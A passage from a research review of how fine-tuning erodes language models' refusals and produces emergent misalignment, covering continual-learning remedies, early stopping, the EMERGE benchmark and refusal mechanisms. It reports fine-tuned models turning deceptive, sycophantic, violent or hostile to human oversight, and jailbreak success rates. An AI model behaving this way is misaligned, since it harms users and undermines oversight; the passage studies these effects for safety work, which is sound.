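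This can't be the whole explanation. Code rarely exercises a model's knowledge of history or medicine, yet Betley and colleagues reported no noticeable loss of knowledge in their insecure-code models. Knowledge that the new data never touches must be sturdier than refusal for some other reason. Kim and colleagues found a sign of this when they added random noise to a model's weights and refusals disappeared while general performance was still falling only slowly. No new task was competing with refusal, so refusal was more fragile than general performance. The noise was probably much stronger than the changes made by ordinary training, though, since random changes the size of a real fine-tune did no harm in *Lost in Refusal*.

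If the damage comes from forgetting, a model should also best retain whatever it learned last. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before. This result fits the prediction, but almost any account would predict the same.

### Remedies from continual learning

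Continual learning is the study of how to train a network on a series of tasks without it forgetting the earlier ones. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested six continual learning methods on refusal. They gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 10,000 prompts, half of which were harmful and half of which only looked harmful, and then used LoRA to train it on maths problems, film-review classification or Python code.

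Three of the methods reuse a small set of stored safety examples, equal to 5% of the number of new examples. Dark experience replay (DER) records the safety-trained model's output scores on the stored examples and penalises any departure from those scores. Refresh learning mixes the stored examples into the new data and adds a brief unlearning step before each update. A-GEM checks whether an update would make the model worse on the stored examples and, if so, removes the conflicting part of the update.

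The others don't replay any safety examples. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's last internal state as it reads the new data. MagMax merges the safety training and the task training afterwards, keeping whichever change to each weight is larger. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

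Here $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is the value of weight *i* after safety training, and $F_i$ is the Fisher information for that weight, which measures how much the safe replies depend on it. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the table, the first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is the score on the new task, both in per cent.

| Method | Maths | Film reviews | Code |
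|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |

The three methods with stored safety examples kept attack success below 2% on every task. This is weaker evidence for forgetting than it seems, because training on refusals should restore them whatever caused the loss. LwF is a better test because it added no refusals to the maths data. It only penalised changes in how the model represented the maths problems, and attack success was 2.7%, compared with 66.0% after ordinary training. So ordinary training seems to have damaged refusal by letting those representations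 change. But the LwF model also learned less maths, scoring 20.4% instead of 24.8%, and part of its safety may come from having changed less overall.

EWC protects the weights that matter most for safety, so its poor result on maths is some evidence against the first view, that safety depends on a small, sensitive part of the model. EWC may have failed because it treats each weight separately and so misses sensitive directions that combine many weights.

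These remedies have limits and side effects. When harmful answers made up a fifth of the maths data, attack success rose to 55.6% under LwF but stayed at 3.5% under DER. Such data trains the model to comply with harmful requests, so preventing drift is no longer enough. Replay methods such as DER may also introduce a different unwanted change, excessive refusal. With 10% harmful answers in the data, the model trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that merely looked dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that too many safety examples led models to reject harmless queries.

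### Smaller steps

Each update moves the weights from θ to θ − η*g*, where η is the learning rate and *g* is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. *K* updates amount to a training time of about *t* = η*K*. When the steps are small, halving η and doubling *K* gives nearly the same weights. Lowering the learning rate while keeping the same number of updates is therefore much like stopping early.

Lowering the learning rate and making more updates to compensate also reduces random drift in the weights. Each gradient comes from a small batch of examples, so it contains a random error. If the errors have a typical size σ, they add up over *K* updates to about ησ√*K*, which equals σ√(η*t*). For the same training time *t*, a learning rate a hundred times lower cuts this drift tenfold. Larger batches also reduce it, because the errors average out. Batch errors could do more damage than noise spread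 evenly over all the weights, because they tend to lie in directions that matter to the model's output.

Kim and colleagues tried such settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with extra passes through the data so that the model still learned. The settings clearly helped with refusal but didn't fully restore it. After training on Dolly, the best settings lowered attack success from 16.0% to 4.6%, and the score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of general ability, rose from 4.46 to 4.89. With Alpaca, attack success fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, and the MT-Bench score dropped slightly. The team counted refusals by searching for key phrases, a crude method, but grades from GPT-4o showed the same trend. On a harder set of jailbreak prompts, attack success fell only modestly, from 57.5% to 48.9%, and the model did worse on complex but harmless prompts.

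Skill also benefits from gentler training. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, fine-tuned small open models on clinical calculations and on matching products to shoppers' searches. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, lower than the 5 × 10⁻⁶ or 2 × 10⁻⁵ of many earlier studies, the models kept much more of their ability at maths, code and following instructions. They usually learned the new task about as well. In the paper's theory, improving by Δ on the new task raises the loss on general text by at most

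$$k_1\Delta+k_2\Delta^2\lambda .$$

Here λ is the step size, which grows with the learning rate, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. The first remains at any learning rate, which fits the finding that a low rate didn't always prevent the loss. Lin and colleagues didn't test refusal or honesty, so their result doesn't explain why conduct changes before skill does, but it does show that skill can suffer from the same settings.

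Training at a lower learning rate can also mean learning less. In *DataRx* (2026), raising the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁴ made versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lose much more of their safety, but it also improved accuracy on most of the new tasks. Mistral, which was the least safe to begin with, lost a good deal of its safety even at the lower rate.

### Stopping before the misalignment appears

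Emergent misalignment looks like the hardest case for this view, because the training data itself is bad. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, argue that even this comes from excess training. They fine-tuned 12 open models and GPT-4o on insecure code, and trained copies on secure code for comparison. They trained each open model with LoRA for one pass through 5,400 examples, which took about 40 updates. They repeated nearly all of these runs with a second random seed, which changes the random details of training.

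In the test for misalignment, each model completed 240 unfinished sentences, three times each, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and about tracking the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code.

A model counted as emergently misaligned if its insecure copy scored significantly worse than its secure copy. GPT-4o met this criterion, as it had in the original study. Of the 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, met it with both seeds, and three more met it with one seed.

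Schreiber and Goldstein then examined checkpoints from throughout the training. They measured how much of the task a model had learned by how insecure its code had become on held-out examples:

$$\text{task learned}=\frac{S_{\text{start}}-S_{\text{now}}}{S_{\text{start}}-S_{\text{end}}}$$

In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the code's security score, *S*, had made 93.3% of its total change by step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 examples. The model's sentence completions were still not measurably worse than those of the secure copy. The other 32 steps produced less than 7% of the change in *S*, while the misalignment gap between the copies grew from about zero to 3.06 points out of 10. With the second seed, the model had learned the whole task by step 8, and the final gap was 4.42. A developer who kept the step-8 checkpoint would have had nearly all of the intended skill with no detectable misalignment.

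Seven runs, across five models, ended in emergent misalignment. The last safe checkpoint came between step 8 and step 36, when the models had learned 93% of the task on average. Misalignment therefore came late relative to progress on the task, but it could still begin early in training. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it began with four-fifths of the training left.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This shrank the gap between the insecure and secure copies from 2.38 points to 0.56, a 76.5% reduction in misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, so a better one may exist.

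Two other studies also suggest that duration matters. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), constraining chosen internal features during training prevented misalignment for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued. Springer and colleagues call the fragility of safety "an intrinsic geometric property" of gradient descent, but their theory implies that stopping early would avoid most of the damage. If the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, as they predict, stopping training a fifth of the way through would cause only 1/625 of it.

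### The order in which behaviour changes

If a model learns the task first and becomes malicious later, it may learn the two separately, and stopping training in between would prevent the malice. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change into finer phases. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's summary of that work, style and persona changed first, and alignment worsened only after those changes had peaked. The change in alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behaviour.

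Not every model follows this order. Schreiber and Goldstein also tracked scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the last checkpoint without a significant decline in that score was step 3, when the model had learned 5.9% of the task. They suggest that some models first learn something general, such as "be deceptive", and write insecure code as a special case of it, in which case early stopping can't help.

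Even if the effects appear in a clear order, they may not have separate causes. A single change could alter a model's style while the change is weak and produce malice only once it has grown strong. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature behaved somewhat like this, becoming more active in models that still scored zero for misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports no reproducible internal shift that predicted when misalignment would start. The models' internal representations drifted back and forth throughout training, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. If malice is the late effect of a change that begins early, a model whose training is stopped early may already have a weak form of that change.

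Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it by giving early-stopped models adversarial system prompts, such as instructions to be evil or malicious. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained copy and 21–27% for the secure copy. Early stopping helped DeepSeek-V3.1 more. When told to be evil, its early-stopped copy gave misaligned completions 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained copy and 36% for the secure one. They conclude that early stopping prevented the misalignment from forming in DeepSeek but only suppressed its expression in Qwen.

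### How avoidable is it?

In these results, "safe" means only that a statistical test found no significant difference between the insecure and secure copies. One run of Llama-3.1-70B narrowly counted as unaffected with a gap of 0.99 points, while a gap of 1.02 in Qwen3-235B counted as misalignment. Matching the secure copy is also a low standard, since 22% of the secure DeepSeek's completions were misaligned even without an adversarial prompt.

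In two of the seven misaligned runs, stopping before misalignment appeared meant keeping less than 90% of the task performance: 87.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 75.1% for one run of Qwen3-235B. Training on reckless medical advice was much worse. It misaligned all 12 models, and none could complete 90% of the learning, measured this time by training loss, before misalignment appeared. Part of the reason is that the test includes questions about human safety, so a model that has learned to give reckless advice will do badly on it almost by definition.

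Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cast doubt on whether a better training schedule could lower the loss on the training data without increasing misalignment. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased steadily as this loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in different patterns. None of the 29 schedules led to clearly better conduct at an equal or lower loss, and the apparent exceptions shrank as the team added test questions.

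This doesn't necessarily contradict the DeepSeek result. A model's loss can keep falling after its task score has levelled off, because the model keeps growing more confident in the target answers. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as having learned the task. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave in only one narrow area, but that the broadly misaligned solution is more stable and more efficient, so further training may also push models towards it.

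The most serious objection comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's own control. The insecure and secure copies trained for equally long, but only the insecure ones became broadly malicious, so excess training can't be the whole cause of the difference. The paper's title is a false choice, because the fully trained DeepSeek was both overtrained and misaligned. In a comparison using harmless data, more training did less harm because the examples were different. When Kim and colleagues trained Llama on 50,000 examples from Orca, another instruction set, attack success was 0.2%, compared with 16.0% after about 14,000 examples from Dolly.

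Forgetting explains lost refusals much better than it explains malice. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, as expected if they were forgetting it. But their starting alignment did not predict the gap between copies trained on insecure code and copies trained on secure code, which is the part of the loss specific to bad data. GPT-4o still refused 98.1% of harmful requests after training on insecure code, against 99.0% after secure code, so it had hardly forgotten how to refuse. If fine-tuning only erased the training that followed pretraining, a misaligned model should answer much as the pretrained model does. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned and pretrained models on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. The scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from those of the pretrained ones, and the average correlation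 between their scores across questions was only 0.30.

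## Does technical competence really survive?

The four views all try to explain why conduct changes while skill survives, but a sceptic can answer that this difference may come only from how the two are measured. If the usual skill tests miss real losses and the usual conduct scores magnify small changes, a model that had become slightly worse at everything would seem to have kept its skill and lost its values.

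### How the tests could mislead

Many skill tests ask for one short answer, and a fault that hardly affects a short answer can ruin a long calculation. Suppose fine-tuning lowers a model's chance of getting each step right from 99.5% to 98.5%, and one wrong step spoils the result. Its score on one-step questions drops by one percentage point, but its score on 40-step problems drops from 82% (0.995⁴⁰) to 55% (0.985⁴⁰). A researcher who used only short questions would report that skill had survived. Very easy tests can also hide losses.

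Conduct scores can also have the opposite fault, changing when the behaviour hasn't. In *Position*, a critique of research on human-like failures in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored answers that fine-tuned models had already written. Under Betley and colleagues' rule, which counts alignment scores below 30 out of 100 as misaligned, a model trained on a legal dataset gave misaligned answers 26.9% of the time. Counting scores of exactly 30 as well raised the figure to 42.0%, apparently because judge models tend to give round numbers. When each answer's score was instead an average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, the figure was 32.7% under either rule. For another model, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and the boundary.

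Gupta and colleagues had fine-tuned the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 harmless exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. With the averaged score, 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. After training on 200 harmless answers about things like manure and stool samples, the rate was 4.5%. They compare this with 4.0% in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. A rate of a few per cent therefore doesn't show that bad data made a model malicious. Weakened safeguards or lost ability could also produce it, and Gupta and colleagues point out that few studies of emergent misalignment have used a broad set of tests to check for lost ability.

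Measured misalignment also depends heavily on the format of the reply, according to a 2025 finding by Craig Dickson cited in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026).

Scores on refusal tests can also vary by chance and fail to distinguish very different replies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues trained two small open models on Dolly and Alpaca, repeating each run with five random seeds, and gave the resulting models 440 unsafe requests. After four passes through Dolly, one copy of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%, though the copies differed only in their seeds and in the chance involved in generating replies. When a user wanted insults for a mother-in-law at Easter dinner, the fine-tuned Llama offered a mild remark about the economy and the fine-tuned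 Mistral produced a string of abuse, but both replies counted as full compliance.

These errors are too small to explain the largest changes in conduct. In Fraser and colleagues' main experiments, both open models became much more compliant than their originals, regardless of the seed. But even a reliable conduct score would not reveal a loss of skill. To answer the sceptic, researchers have to measure conduct and skill in the same models and compare those models with controls.

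### EMERGE

Domingues and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the critique, built a benchmark called EMERGE to do this. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code, wrong medical and legal advice, false mathematics and sycophantic replies. All 104 resulting models were trained with LoRA for one pass at the same learning rate.

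The conduct test has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour: abuse, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (invented facts) and sycophancy. For each fine-tuned model, the team left out items on the topic it was trained on, because a model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice has only learned its task. This follows the definition in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026), which reserves the term "emergent misalignment" for a broader shift of "personality" or "mode".

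The team also trained matched control models in the same way and on the same prompts, but with good answers. The one exception is insecure code, which shares less than 5% of its prompts with its control, secure code.

The team measures skill with three tests that need no judge: multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge), school maths problems (GSM8K), and instruction-following tasks checked by a program (IFEval). If skill falls by more than 5 points, averaged across the three tests, while misalignment rises, the team flags the result as possibly confounded, since lost ability might account for some of the apparent misconduct.

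Two judge models from different companies grade conduct, using the probability-weighted scores that Gupta and colleagues recommend. The ranking of the eight models barely changed across 15 combinations of cut-offs. The judges agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.80) but only moderately with a human annotator (0.59 and 0.60). On deception, agreement with the annotator was lower still, at 0.44 and 0.36, though each figure comes from only about 22 answers. Consistent scores can still be wrong. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, found that fine-tuning on personal essays made models answer a personality questionnaire more consistently, yet no model reproduced more than 3 of the 32 personality profiles it was supposed to show.

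### Measuring change against the room left

EMERGE expresses each change in conduct as a share of the room the model had left to get worse. If a model behaves badly on a fraction *r* of the items before training and *r′* afterwards, its shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means that every scored answer is now bad. If no bad answer has become acceptable, the shift is the share of originally acceptable answers that turned bad.

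The shift depends heavily on the starting rate. A rise of 17 points gives a shift of 0.425 (0.17/0.40) from a base of 0.60, but only 0.173 (0.17/0.98) from a base of 0.02. This matters most for deception, where the original models already behaved badly on 40% to 70% of the items. Google's Gemma-4-31B has a deception shift of 0.425, but its rate of bad behavior rose only 12 points. Mistral's Ministral-3-14B has a shift of 0.462 for hostility to humans, which is a rise of 46 points because its base rate was zero.

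The formula also treats improvement unevenly. No shift can exceed 1, but a model whose rate fell from 0.60 to zero would score −0.60/0.40, or −1.5, while one whose rate fell from 0.02 to zero would score about −0.02. The team's average across the eight behaviours therefore gives more weight to changes, in either direction, in behaviours that were initially common. Domingues and colleagues also publish the raw rates, which are the safer guide to how much a model changed.

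### Where skill held and where it didn't

The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Skill and the share of coherent answers are changes in percentage points.

| Model | Conduct shift | Skill | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
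| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Llama-3.3-70B is the clearest case of conduct changing while skill survived. It expressed hostility to humans on 35% of the relevant items, up from zero, and its rate of abusive content rose by 31 points. Its skill score fell by only 1.7 points. The conduct of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B changed less, and their average skill scores rose slightly.

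Ministral had the largest shift but also lost 6.7 points of skill, so its result is confounded. It is also the only model that changed much after training on good answers. Training on secure code shifted it by 0.275, while no other control in the study exceeded 0.090. Lost knowledge may well explain some of its extra hallucinations, but it is a poor explanation for its hostility to humans, because a model doesn't need to know school science to avoid saying that AI should escape human oversight. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much skill as Ministral but shifted less than half as far.

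Qwen3.8-27B's overall rate of bad behaviour barely changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that LoRA had little effect on it because 48 of its 64 layers pass information between words through a mechanism other than standard attention, which the added matrices didn't modify. Another of their results supports this. They checked whether models trained to hallucinate did so on subjects absent from the training data. Llama-3.3-70B had a shift of 0.974, Gemma-4-31B 0.010 and Qwen3.8-27B zero. The check used only 23 questions, but it suggests that the two steadiest models had hardly learned the bad behaviour that the data taught directly, so their intact skill is not evidence that skill survives a change of conduct.

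### Could lost skill explain the bad conduct?

Judges assess hallucination, sycophancy, deception and discrimination by comparing each answer with a correct one, so lost skill could most easily be mistaken for misconduct in these areas. For example, a model that has forgotten a fact may seem to be lying about it. Across the fine-tuned models, larger losses of skill were only weakly correlated with larger shifts in these behaviours, with coefficients between −0.04 and −0.27.

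The comparison with matched controls is stronger evidence. The models trained on bad answers shifted by an average of 0.261 on these four behaviours, while their controls shifted by −0.023. The two groups differed in skill by only 1.5 points, so a general decline in ability, of the kind these three tests can detect, doesn't explain the change in conduct.

The averages hide some substantial losses. After fine-tuning on wrong legal advice, the eight models lost an average of 10.6 points on ARC-Challenge, 5.6 on GSM8K and 0.3 on IFEval. The mean loss across the three benchmarks was 5.5 points, which is over the team's own limit. GSM8K scores fell after training on eight of the 11 datasets that didn't teach maths. Saying that skill survived is therefore accurate for some combinations of model and data, but overstates the result for others.

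Even a clear drop on a skill test is ambiguous, because a model that has learned to give wrong legal advice might also choose wrong answers on a science exam while still knowing the right ones.

The falls in coherence are a better reason to doubt that competence survives. Judges mark an answer as incoherent when it rambles or misses the point of the question. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B's share of coherent answers dropped by 26.5 points, although its average skill score rose. Its ability to hold a conversation had deteriorated in some way that none of the three skill tests showed. Leaving incoherent answers out of the conduct scores might have distorted those scores, but the shifts in conduct kept the same order when the team recalculated them using only items it could score both before and after training.

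Misaligned models can still be coherent. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) describes misaligned models, trained on new datasets, that gave coherent answers 99% of the time, compared with 67% in earlier work. These models would be better subjects for studying whether skill survives.

### What a single misalignment rate hides

Most studies summarize a model's behavior with one number, usually the share of misaligned answers to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose. Domingues and colleagues put those questions to all 104 fine-tuned models. The share of misaligned answers was a good guide to how much a model had changed overall (its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84), but not to what had changed.

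Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions but a discrimination shift of 0.18. Training on false mathematics also produced a rate of zero, with a deception shift of 0.31. Training for sycophancy and training for hallucination caused similar average shifts (0.33 and 0.31), but the misalignment rate was 17% after sycophancy training and 8% after hallucination training.

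The same thing happened with individual models. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The eight questions are about things like ruling the world, so it isn't surprising that they reveal hostility better than deception. A developer who relied on them could conclude that fine-tuning had preserved the model's conduct as well as its skill, even though the model had started to mislead its users.

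### Training that lowers skill

The opposite also occurs. In experiments from May 2026, researchers trained student models on a teacher model's answers to the everyday questions in Alpaca. The students mostly kept their scores on MMLU and IFEval, but some did much worse on olympiad problems and on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Both kinds of problem usually take long chains of written reasoning, and on MATH-500 the losses were greater on the harder problems. This is the pattern in the 40-step example, and it shows that a model can pass a standard knowledge test after losing much of its performance in mathematics.

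The most likely cause of the lost skill is that students pick up the teacher's writing style and then have to reason in it without having practised. When researchers trained Qwen3 models on answers without written reasoning, and turned reasoning on only for the test, the models kept much more of their skill. Training on a teacher's lists of three-digit numbers, which have almost no style to copy, also did much less damage. Weak teachers don't fully explain the loss, because Qwen models lost skill even when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are. Removing the maths questions from Alpaca made no difference either.

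The skill was mostly still there. A small amount of training on everyday answers that the student had written before any training from the teacher usually restored its performance, even though those answers were unrelated to the maths tests. Starting a solution with some text from the original model also helped. In another experiment, the researchers trained students with two labelled modes and found the damage in only one of them. Recovery wasn't always complete, however. Allowing one Qwen student up to 64 attempts at each olympiad problem narrowed the gap with the original model but didn't close it.

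### Is this a double dissociation?

Llama-3.3-70B changed its conduct and kept its skill, whereas these students lost skill after training on harmless answers. The student experiments measured only skill, so we don't know whether the students' conduct stayed the same, as a double dissociation would require.

There is reason to doubt that technical skill survives fine-tuning. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model, and when Qi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues fine-tuned other companies' models on these ordinary answers, refusals weakened. Guo and colleagues' Llama also lost a good part of its MMLU score under full fine-tuning, so the same data may harm both skill and refusal.

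In EMERGE, training on false mathematics changed the models' conduct as well as their GSM8K scores. It lowered those scores by 22.6 points and shifted the deception score by 0.31, but left the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions at zero. A researcher who measured conduct only by that rate would have wrongly concluded that skill had collapsed while conduct survived, and reported a double dissociation. The fall in GSM8K scores is also hard to interpret, because the training data had taught the models to give wrong answers to maths problems.

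A fair test of whether conduct and technical skill can change separately would fine-tune two copies of the same checkpoint. The first would train on bad advice. The second would train on another model's everyday answers, mixed with refusals and honest corrections written by the original model to protect its conduct. The evidence for separate change would be much stronger if, on the same tests, the first copy's conduct changed but its long-form maths didn't get worse, while the second copy's maths got worse but its conduct didn't change.

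### Do larger models change more?

Skill may hold up better in larger models. The two models that exceeded EMERGE's 5-point threshold have 14 billion and 4 billion weights, and the warm Llama-8b that did worse on MMLU was also small. EMERGE's four models with 27 billion weights or more all stayed within 1.7 points. But Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B also kept their scores, so size isn't the only factor.

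Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning changes conduct more in larger models. Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and 0.90 after training on reckless medical advice. EMERGE found no clear relationship. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the first correlation comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights, and EMERGE's largest model has 70 billion. In the size range both studies cover, Schreiber and Goldstein also found little consistent misalignment from insecure code. They read Dickson's results, from models of 1 to 32 billion weights, as a tendency for larger models to be less misaligned, but that correlation wasn't statistically significant.

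The correlation for code is fragile. It covers 13 models, and two of the largest are versions of the same DeepSeek model. Averaged over two seeds, the gap between insecure and secure copies was 1.5 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.1 for Qwen3-235B, which is more than three times the size. There is also no general size below which models are safe. Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a model with half a billion weights, using data that caused it more effectively than insecure code.

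Comparisons within one family of models also disagree, though they should be cleaner. In EMERGE, Qwen3-8B shifted slightly more than Qwen3-32B. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by James Chua and colleagues in which medical data made Qwen3-32B misaligned about 42% of the time and Qwen3-8B at most 9%. One possible reason is the learning rate. EMERGE used the same rate for every model, while Schreiber and Goldstein adjusted it for each one, so the studies may have trained large and small models with different intensity.

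In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained six Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 32 billion weights, each on its own output. The larger the model, the more its compliance with harmful requests rose. But the smaller models complied more often at the start, so they had less room to get worse. The paper plots raw differences. EMERGE's formula would shrink the trend but couldn't eliminate it, because the smallest model's compliance fell.

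The evidence for a size effect is therefore fairly good for very large models trained on insecure code, but inconsistent below about 70 billion weights. Settling the question would require training models from one family, from small to very large, until each had learned the task equally well.

### Skill tests that could settle the matter

The most informative test would use multi-step problems that the original model solves about half the time, so that the fine-tuned model's score has room to fall. It should include long programming tasks as well as maths, and free-form answers as well as multiple choice.

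It would also have to be large. Suppose a model answers the same *n* questions before and after fine-tuning, and *b* answers change from right to wrong while *c* change from wrong to right. Its score falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and when the fall is small, its standard error is about

$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Finding "no significant difference" on a small test is weak evidence that skill survived fine-tuning. If a test has 200 questions and 30 answers change between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 2.7 points, so a real loss of 5 points could pass for chance. With 2,000 questions and 300 such changes, the standard error falls to about 0.9 points. To show that skill survived, the confidence interval has to exclude any loss big enough to matter, and several training seeds are needed to show that the result isn't luck.

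When a score does fall, an experiment can help show whether the model has lost the skill or stopped using it. Researchers could give the model many attempts at each problem, begin its solutions with text from the original model, or briefly train it on answers it gave to unrelated questions before fine-tuning. Ministral-3-14B would be a good model for such experiments. If the brief training restored its test scores but left it hostile to humans, its skill would have survived the change in conduct.

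## Is the old conduct erased or only overridden?

A short course of training on a model's own old answers can restore much of its lost skill at maths, which suggests that the skill was still there. Researchers have run similar tests on conduct. If fine-tuning has only overridden a model's refusals or honesty with a newer tendency, the model can still produce them, and a small correction should bring them back. A model whose refusals or honesty have been erased should relearn them about as slowly as one that never had them.

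The first view predicts quick recovery, because the model still recognises harmful requests and has only stopped refusing them. The character view also predicts quick recovery, because the original assistant should still be among the characters the model can play. If correlated traits caused the change, training a warm model to be cooler should restore its candour even if the training doesn't target candour. The forgetting view predicts that recovery will take longer after longer harmful training.

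### A wrapper over old abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed an early version of the idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They suggested that if a pretrained model computes *f*(*x*), the fine-tuned model often computes *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *g* is a small addition they call a wrapper.

In one experiment, researchers trained small models to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* on strings that always had one more *b* than *a*. The models seem to have learned to count the *a*s as before and add one, which gives the right answer on these strings. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons improved the count of *a*s and spoiled the count of *b*s.

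The team then retrained the models to count *a*s. This took 100 to 1,000 steps in the easier cases and about 3,000 in the hardest. A control model that had never learned to count *a*s needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so even in the hardest case the old ability reduced the number of steps by about a third.

They repeated the test with models that write short stories, which they had fine-tuned to avoid plot twists. After 30 steps of retraining, the share of one model's stories with twists rose from 12% to 56%, while the share for a control that had seen no twists in pretraining rose from 12% to 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may rest on only 16 stories. The training loss, which is firmer evidence, fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

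The abilities that survived in these experiments came from pretraining. A chat model learns to refuse after pretraining, so its refusals may be a wrapper, and Jain and colleagues warn that a developer could accidentally remove it. Their work helps explain why skill survives fine-tuning, but it leaves open whether refusals do.

### Reading and copying the refusal signal

Guo and colleagues looked for surviving refusals inside Llama-3.1-8B, using the version with about 10,000 extra safety examples and the same model after 100 Alpaca examples. Their first tool was the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate state as if it were its output. Normally a model converts only the state after its last layer into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the state $h_\ell$ after any layer ℓ:

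$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a state into scores. The team chose one set of tokens that tend to open a refusal, *R*, and another that tend to open a compliant answer, *C*, and computed a refusal margin at the point where the reply begins:

$$m_\ell=\max_{t\in R} z_{\ell,t}-\max_{t\in C} z_{\ell,t}$$

In the safe model, the refusal score climbed through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. In the fine-tuned model it still climbed, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. This looks like an override. Measuring the same scores on harmless requests would be a useful control, because the refusal score might climb somewhat whatever the user asks.

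The second tool, activation patching, copies internal activity from one model into another. The team ran both models on the same harmful request, replaced the fine-tuned model's state after one layer with the safe model's, and measured how much of the difference in the final margin this made up:

$$\text{effect}(\ell)=\frac{m^{\text{patched at }\ell}-m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}{m^{\text{safe}}-m^{\text{fine-tuned}}}$$

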